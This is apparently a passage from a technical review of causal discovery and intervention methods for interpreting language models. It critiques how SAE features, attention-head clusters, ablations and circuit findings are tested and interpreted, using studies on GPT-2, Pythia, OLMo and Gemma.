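The "tracing" baseline is named after causal tracing, which accompanies ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a model. Causal tracing corrupts the model's input and restores activations to identify which ones matter. The baseline only ranks features by their variance, without corrupting inputs or restoring activations. The SAE baseline ranks features by how strongly they fire.

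### What the Causal Fidelity Score leaves untested

The score $\Delta_i$ is computed from the fitted graph without running GPT-2 again, although Meherab and colleagues call it intervention-based. Setting a feature to zero in a linear formula changes each prediction by the feature's value times the weight of the corresponding arrow, so $\Delta_i$ equals the feature's total activation multiplied by the average weight of its positive outgoing arrows. Errors in the fitted graph can therefore make the score wrong too.

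The choice of comparison also inflates the score. Meherab and colleagues report that most random features have no outgoing arrows. Such a feature has an effect of zero, which sends the ratio to the cap of 10. Suppose every feature that has arrows has exactly the same effect, so that the graph is no help in finding influential ones. If a share $q$ of the random features have no arrows, the score is still

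$$(1-q)\times 1 + q \times 10 = 1 + 9q,$$

which is 5.5 when $q$ is one half. An average of 5.65 therefore needs no difference between the selected features and other features with arrows. The baselines score lower partly because they can select features without arrows.

Meherab and colleagues call their result a lower bound because the cap reduces the largest ratios. They also suggest drawing the random features only from those with outgoing arrows. In the example above, that would lower the score from 5.5 to 1.

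The random baseline is also puzzling. If half of all features had no arrows, comparing random features with other random features would give an average of 2.75 in the same example. The reported average is 1.032 (standard deviation 0.034) for all three sets of questions, even though their graphs differ.

The score can't show whether arrows point the right way. Reversing every arrow would produce a different list of features with many outgoing arrows, and the procedure would again compare them with features that often have none. The score also excludes missing arrows, because $D_i$ includes only arrows that the method drew, and it excludes arrows with negative weights.

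The LogiQA result needs particular caution because the recorded prompts are almost empty. The dataset stores each question's context in separate fields. If GPT-2 saw only those prompts, it had hardly any logic problems to solve. Yet LogiQA has the highest score, and Meherab and colleagues interpret its chain-like graph as a sign of sequential deduction.

### How SAE features violate the assumptions

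**Most feature values are zero.** Only 13 of 256 features are active per question, so an average feature fires on about 15 of the 300 questions, and two independent average features would be expected to fire together on fewer than one. The 64 selected features fire more often, but even if they accounted for all 13 active features on every question, an average pair would fire together on only about 12. Choosing exactly 13 also creates dependence, because one feature can become active only if another drops out. Some features in the study never varied, so their correlations were undefined.

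**Split and mixed concepts.** Suppose that in the sport and cookery example the SAE has no sport feature, only two narrower ones that each fire on a different half of the sport texts. Conditioning on just one of them leaves units $A$ and $B$ dependent. Among the texts where it does not fire, a third are still about sport, and the covariance of $A$ and $B$ is $0.64 \times \tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 = 0.142$, barely below the original 0.16. A graph that omits the other feature would show a false link between $A$ and $B$.

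Song and colleagues measured little splitting on a standard benchmark, with an average of 1.04 features per tested concept in Pythia-160M and 1.27 in Gemma-2-2B. But their tables suggest the opposite problem, where one feature represents several concepts. Feature 2592 stands for a court's location, the word "research", the word "magazine" and a JavaScript module in different examples, so an arrow into it has no single meaning.

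**Reconstruction error.** The part of an activation that an SAE fails to reconstruct remains in the residual stream and can affect later layers, so it can be a hidden common cause of later activations. In the Causal Concept Graphs study, the reconstruction error fell from about 1 to 0.45 during training. If the activations had unit variance, as the starting value suggests, the features do not capture almost half of the variance. Dropping 192 of the 256 features from the graph adds more hidden causes. A researcher can calculate the reconstruction error exactly and include it as a node, but it is a vector with as many dimensions as the original activation.

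A feature that takes the value 1 when it fires has a variance of 0.0099 if it fires on 1% of texts and 0.09 if it fires on 10%. With squared error and only two features, the arrow always runs from the lower-variance feature to the higher-variance one, so here it runs from the rare feature to the common one regardless of the true causal direction. Meherab and colleagues do not mention standardising their features. Standardising would remove this bias, but it would also remove the information that least squares uses to choose a direction.

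**Dependence on the SAE.** Since an SAE's features are not unique, training another SAE can produce a different graph. Meherab and colleagues describe their graphs as stable across five random seeds because the scores were similar, but they don't report how many arrows the graphs shared. A direct check would match similar features between two SAEs and count the arrows in common. Two random graphs with 240 arrows each among 64 features would share about 14, so a useful method should produce graphs that share many more.

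### PC and FCI on features or attention heads

A brief search found no published study that runs PC or FCI on SAE features or attention heads. Rohekar and colleagues use a constraint-based algorithm, but the nodes in their causal graphs are tokens.

The closest thing is a plan in Mechanistic Validity's *A13 — Causal Discovery (NOTEARS / PC)*, part of an online collection of methods for checking circuits. It proposes running NOTEARS and PC on the activations of attention heads and MLPs, then counting how many edges one must add, delete or reverse to turn the resulting graph into a known circuit. The page reports no results, and the PC program is still an empty placeholder. The page recommends treating any graph found this way as a hypothesis to test by intervention.

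Unlike features from one layer, heads in different layers can affect each other, so some of the arrows could be real. But the example commands use only 40 prompts, and GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 MLPs. Even with one number per component, 40 components will usually predict any other component perfectly on 40 prompts, whether or not they affect it. The usual test of partial correlation also stops working once PC conditions on 37 components. A fair trial would need thousands of prompts, and it could use the order of the layers to rule out arrows from later layers to earlier ones.

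## Checking inferred structure by intervening on the network

Anyone who can record a network's activations can also change them. To find out whether feature A affects feature B, a researcher can switch A off, rerun the same texts and see whether B changes. This test doesn't assume faithfulness, and hidden common causes can't distort the result because the texts are the same in both runs. This raises the question of why researchers would infer causes from recordings at all.

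### The case for observation and the case against

Intervening on every component takes far more computation than observing them all, which is the main reason to infer structure from observation first. Recording 1,000 texts takes 1,000 runs and captures every activation. Switching off each of 16,384 SAE features in one layer, on the same texts, takes over 16 million runs. Those runs measure each feature's total effect on everything after it, but isolating its direct effect on a particular later feature takes further experiments. Testing groups of components takes even more runs. OLMo 1B, a small open language model, has 256 attention heads and therefore 8.8 billion possible groups of five. Observation can at least suggest which groups to test.

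Recordings also contain only activations that the model produces on natural text. An intervention can create combinations of activations that never occur otherwise, and the model's response to them may reveal little about its normal behaviour.

The argument against inferring structure from observational data is that researchers already know the network's wiring. They don't know which connections matter for a task, but interventions measure that directly. Interventions can also be quick when there are few components. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, recovered the known attention heads for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small in about seven minutes on an ordinary processor, by copying each head's output from one run into another.

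Dependence between components has several possible explanations. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, lists three for heads that are active on the same texts. The heads may perform a task together, they may respond to the same upstream signal but contribute little to the output, or they may all add a similar signal that the rest of the network has to cancel. In the third case, removing them could even help.

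A sensible compromise is to use observation to propose candidate structures and intervention to test them. This saves work only if a reasonable share of the candidates pass.

### Removing clusters of attention heads

Xu tested this compromise on three models with at most about a billion active parameters. For each of 2,000 texts, Xu recorded every head's largest attention weight at one position and marked the head as focused if that weight was above its median. Xu then used logistic regression to predict each head's state from the states of all the others. If this statistical model is right, a coefficient of zero between two heads means that they are conditionally independent given the rest. Xu clustered heads with large coefficients, zeroed the outputs of one cluster, and compared the damage with that from zeroing each of five random sets of heads of the same size.

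Each score in the table is the cluster's effect minus the average effect of the five random sets, divided by the standard deviation of those five effects. Damage means a higher loss, lower accuracy and a lower logit for the correct token.

| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss | Loss score | Accuracy score | Logit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B, repeated sequences | 5 | +1.85 | 1.83 | −1.97 | −2.68 |
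| Pythia 1B, repeated sequences | 25 | +2.69 | 2.05 | −1.16 | −2.06 |
| OLMo 1B, natural text | 10 | +1.44 | 36.4 | −50.6 | −50.9 |
| Pythia 1B, natural text | 9 | +0.05 | 1.95 | −9.9 | −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural text | 22 | −0.65 | −5.64 | −0.22 | −2.97 |

Xu counts the first four as passes, one of them weak, but the evidence for them is uneven. With only five random sets, a cluster no different from a random one would still do the most damage of the six one time in six. The three loss scores near 2 correspond to one-sided p-values of about 0.07 to 0.09, allowing for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from five values. OLMo could barely do the repeated-sequence task to begin with, and its accuracy went from 1% before the removal to 0.25% after.

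The natural-text results are much stronger, but they may partly reflect which layers the heads are in. OLMo's cluster lies in the first two layers and Pythia's in the first four, while the random sets appear to come from any layer. The output of early heads feeds into every later layer, so random sets from the same layers would be a fairer comparison. Xu used same-layer random sets for the repeated sequences, where removing random heads from OLMo's first layer raised the loss by 0.60 on average.

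In the Pythia test on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05. The loss is the negative log probability of the correct token, and adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Since the loss barely moved, the other logits that mattered must have fallen by nearly as much. The logit score of −52.5 therefore mostly measures a shift that has no effect on predictions. Xu instead takes the small rise in loss as a sign that later layers partly rebuilt what the cluster had contributed. The fall in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence than the logit score that the cluster matters.

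OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of 64 expert networks in each layer. Clustering on all the natural texts produced almost no structure that matched known types of head. Xu therefore sorted the texts into four groups by their routing and repeated the analysis in each. In one group of 637 texts, the clusters agreed with the known types at 0.191 on an index where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. Ten random splits of the texts averaged 0.085, and none reached 0.191.

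This was a real finding by statistical standards, yet removing the 22 heads improved the loss, lowering it by 0.65 on the group's own texts and 1.25 on the others, compared with 0.08 and 0.20 for random heads. The correct token's logit also fell on the group's own texts. Xu describes this as the wrong direction, although the study's own criterion counts a lower logit as damage. The loss is the better guide here too, and its fall shows that these heads were not helping the model predict the next token. This result covers one cluster in one mixture-of-experts model, so it doesn't show that the method fails for the whole architecture.

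Xu also tested the popular shortcut of judging a head's function by where it attends, and found that a distinctive attention pattern was neither necessary nor sufficient for a head to matter. At an early training checkpoint of OLMo, removing the heads that would later attend to the first token reduced accuracy, even though they did not yet show that pattern. At an early checkpoint of Pythia, heads that attended sharply to the previous token could be removed without harm.

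### Selective features that hardly matter

Observing when SAE features fire can also suggest a larger causal role than removing them shows. Munigety trained an SAE on late-layer activations of GPT-2 small and found features that fired strongly when a particular name was the right answer. Removing one reduced the model's preference for that name by about 0.7 logits, compared with an average preference of 3.73. With fifteen of them removed together, the model was still right on 98% of prompts. Those fifteen features explained 31% of the variance in the activations, while the whole SAE explained 99.7%, so plenty of other information remained.

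More selective features also tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. With fifteen features, the 95% interval would run from about −0.83 to −0.07, so the strength of the correlation is uncertain. Still, the result gives little reason to expect the most selective features to be the most important.

Munigety also found that the features could fire as before but have much smaller effects when the names, wording or other content of the prompts changed. The strongest attention head's effect changed less. Copying its output restored 96% of the difference between correct and corrupted runs on reworded prompts, compared with 102% on the original ones.

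### Single-token features by layer and SAE family

A larger study, *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked at the simplest features, those that respond to one word and its variants. Everyone can agree that removing such a feature should make the model less likely to produce that word. The researchers found candidates by comparing each feature's direction with the model's token embeddings. They subtracted the feature from the residual stream wherever it fired and compared the change in the word's logit with the change from removing other features of similar strength.

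| Model | SAE family | Layers with significant damage | Layers whose features affected later readouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 25 of 26 |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 41 of 42 |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 24 of 26 |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 10 of 32 |
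| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

After correction for multiple tests, 178 of 208 layers showed significant damage. This is good evidence that these features usually affect the output, but the effects are too small to call most of the features necessary. Across all the models, removing a feature for an ordinary noun lowered the noun's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6%. Only 13% of these features changed the logit by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had a larger effect, with an average drop of 0.52.

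The effect of removing a feature depended on its layer. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, removing a feature from the last quarter of the layers changed the word's logit by 0.26 on average, compared with 0.02 in the first quarter. Early removals had little effect on the final logit but disrupted the layers in between about seven times as much as late removals did. Measuring only the output could therefore miss an early feature that many later features depend on.

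The differences between SAE families are harder to interpret. With LlamaScope, subtracting a feature left the word's rank within a factor of two of its original value for 96% to 98% of features, measured in a readout from the same layer. The subtraction left most of the information about the word in place. The study calls this recovery and attributes it to redundancy, but no later component had acted by that point to recover anything.

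The full-depth tests also used LlamaScope only on Llama-based models and the other two families only on Gemma models, so differences between LlamaScope and the others could come from either the SAE or the model. Comparisons within Gemma models are more informative. BatchTopK features had larger effects than GemmaScope features for 627 matched words, but the difference went the other way when the researchers varied only the SAE's activation function, in one layer. The choice of SAE therefore affects the result even for single words, and an ablation result for one SAE's feature may not hold for the matching feature in another.

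### Right answers through the wrong route

Interventions can also mislead. Suppose two features always match on natural texts, so that the pair is either (0, 0) or (1, 1), and a later unit fires only when the first exceeds the second by more than 0.5. This unit never fires on natural texts. If a researcher copies the first feature from a text where it is 1 into a text where both are 0, the pair becomes (1, 0) and the unit fires. If the unit also pushes the output towards the expected answer, the experiment will seem to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't use on natural texts.

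*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many standard interventions take activations outside their natural distribution. It is harder to tell when this matters. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, all inactive on every test prompt, and then ran about 1.4 million interventions. By switching the pathways off, they could tell exactly which successful interventions had depended on them.

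Distance from natural activations, the obvious warning sign, did not reliably identify the false successes. On a task about pronouns, a false success was further from natural activations than a genuine one in only 21% to 46% of comparisons, depending on the model and the type of pathway, so the false successes were often closer. The figure never exceeded 62% on either task.

Searching for a good intervention made the problem worse. Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find the direction in activation space that best controls an output. When Liu and Chen ran it on the pronoun task with pathways that drove neurons outside their usual range, 81% to 100% of its successes came mainly through those pathways. The search objective rewards changing the answer, whether or not the change goes through the model's usual route.

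Liu and Chen's check restricts later neurons to the values they take in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. It worked well when a pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but poorly on the larger models when only the combination of values was unusual. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. The figure was about 30% in one stress test on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, where the search could not use the main directions that carry the real signal. The low figures are reassuring about ordinary experiments on GPT-2 and Pythia, but the check would miss pathways that keep each neuron within its range.

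### Compensation and what "removal" means

Removing a component can also change what other components do. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that when researchers ablated one set of attention heads, others became more important, so ablation and direct measures of a component's contribution often disagreed. One interpretation is that the other heads act as a backup when the first set fails.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the supposed backups were active all along, pushing the other way. They gave four chat models true and false statements in matched pairs and varied the signal in one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. A dose $\lambda$ of 1 leaves such a neuron alone, 0 sets it halfway between its values on the two statements, and −1 gives it the value from the opposite statement. The contribution of a later component $r$ to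 the verdict then followed a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda .$$

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at doses in between, whereas a backup that switched on only past some threshold would have produced a bend. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components for their links to words about truth and falsity, so the sample was not random. The line also held only for doses between −1 and 1.

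Suppose a neuron contributes $3\lambda$ directly to the verdict, and a later component compensates by contributing $-\lambda$. Normally $\lambda = 1$, so the total is 2, and setting $\lambda$ to 0 reduces it to 0. Ablation therefore measures the neuron's total effect, which is 2, rather than its direct effect, which is 3. Unless a study specifies which effect it is meant to measure, we can't tell whether compensation has distorted the result. This partial cancellation is a milder version of the cancelling paths that violate faithfulness, so the components that complicate ablation can also hide an effect from an independence test.

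The dose scale shows a problem with setting activations to zero, as Xu did. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the neutral value is 3. Zero is well beyond the value for "false", at a dose of −3 on the true statement and +3 on the false one. Zeroing the neuron would therefore give every statement a stronger "false" signal than an actual false statement produces, rather than removing the signal. The result of the circuit test based on HSIC similarly depended on the method of removal.

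Ahmad and colleagues also found that a component's response strength correlated with how closely its input weights matched the neuron's output direction, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 depending on the model. The weights can be read without recording or changing anything, so they could help choose candidates for either kind of study.

### Many circuits pass the same test

Even a perfectly clean intervention may not single out one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their first example computed exclusive-or (XOR) and had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output.

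In the first of two searches, they ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found 536 readings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in all.

The second search started from algorithms for XOR, which can be computed, for instance, as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". For each of two candidate algorithms, Méloux and colleagues looked for neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps, meaning that swapping the neurons' values between inputs changed the output exactly as the same swap would in the algorithm. They found such neurons for both algorithms, and counted 159 different ways to match an algorithm to the network.

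Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

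These counts probably exaggerate the practical difficulty. XOR has only four input combinations, too few to rule out many candidates, and some of the 85 circuits may differ only by a connection that does nothing. The first search also tested only whether a circuit was sufficient, not whether the rest of the network was irrelevant. But the 159 fits passed a causal test with a perfect score, and they included two different algorithms. Interventions can therefore establish how the network responds without determining which simpler description of those responses to choose.

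Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found something similar in a real language model, GPT-2 small, in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for circuits that perform the indirect-object task when every connection outside the circuit is set to zero, and penalised each new circuit for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two of the circuits they found had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both were right every time. They shared only 96 connections, about twice as many as expected by chance.

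Chen and colleagues show that two circuits can each do the task alone, but this doesn't establish that the intact model uses either of them. They conclude, more strongly, that a model can have several mechanisms for one task during normal operation, unlike backups that take over after damage. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give, even though the remaining network still contained 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections. The second circuit evidently needs either the 96 connections it shares with the first or the absence of much of the rest of the model.

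How much this matters depends on what the circuit is for. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control behaviour can accept any explanation that lets them do so reliably. But removing a dangerous ability requires knowing that no other route to it remains, so finding one working circuit is not enough.

### Who decides what the variables are?

Every method so far needs a list of variables first. Joshi and colleagues argue that causal inference can constrain the choice of variables. They separate claims into three levels, which are observations, interventions and counterfactuals about a single case, and argue that evidence at one level can't support a claim at the next. For example, copying a set of activations from another run may show that the set is sufficient to change behaviour. Calling it "the mechanism" also implies that the set is necessary and that no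 other set would work.

They ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to estimate and which alternative explanations their evidence can't rule out. Suppose an autoencoder without a sparsity penalty represents speech with one number and music with another. If the encoder rotated this pair of numbers by 45 degrees and the decoder rotated them back, the reconstruction would be identical, but each number would mix speech and music. Causal representation learning studies which additional data or constraints exclude such mixtures. Under suitable assumptions, pairs of texts that differ in only a few concepts can be enough. How much mixing is tolerable depends on the use. A linear classifier works equally well after the rotation, but editing a single concept requires the separate numbers.

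Counterfactual claims require a model of what stays fixed, so Joshi and colleagues regard them as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for neural networks. For individual activations, the network's own code is that model, and a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one value changed. The difficulty remains for concepts such as honesty, because nobody has code that specifies which activations make up honesty.

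A more sceptical view is that no procedure can validate the variables without human judgement. Causal inference takes well-defined variables as given. Epidemiologists can't estimate "the effect of obesity" until they say what would change a person's weight, because surgery, diet and illness have different effects on health. "Helpfulness" in a chatbot is just as poorly defined. It might mean doing what the user asks, or doing so without creating legal risk for the company, and we would learn little about one from an experiment on the other. Algorithms that discover variables also depend on human judgement, because somebody chose the data, the form of the representation and the penalty. Liu and Chen cite a proof that a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm, so the mapping has to be constrained too. On this view, people have to read examples and decide whether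 a variable means what its name suggests, and they should publish the labelling procedure along with the code.

Joshi and colleagues have a good answer to part of this. They accept that supervision never disappears and only moves to another stage, but their theory identifies which assumption to check and what will go wrong if it fails. Where sentiment and topic always change together, a human judge may approve a "sentiment" feature that mixes the two. The theory predicts that this feature will fail on texts where one changes without the other, so the researcher knows to collect such texts. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised, that look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet.

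The sceptic's best reply is that a theorem can guarantee recovery of whatever varied in the data, but can't guarantee that what varied was sentiment. Somebody still has to choose the pairs of texts and confirm that they differ in sentiment as people understand it. I find this convincing about what a variable means, but the argument doesn't apply to whether the model uses it. Munigety's features had clear meanings that any reader could confirm, yet the model performed almost as well without fifteen of them.

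Researchers can measure the error rate of human labels. Before running a causal test, they can have two people label the same hundred texts and use the disagreements to judge how well the definition works. Conditioning on labels that contain errors can leave a spurious dependence, as it can with an imperfect probe.
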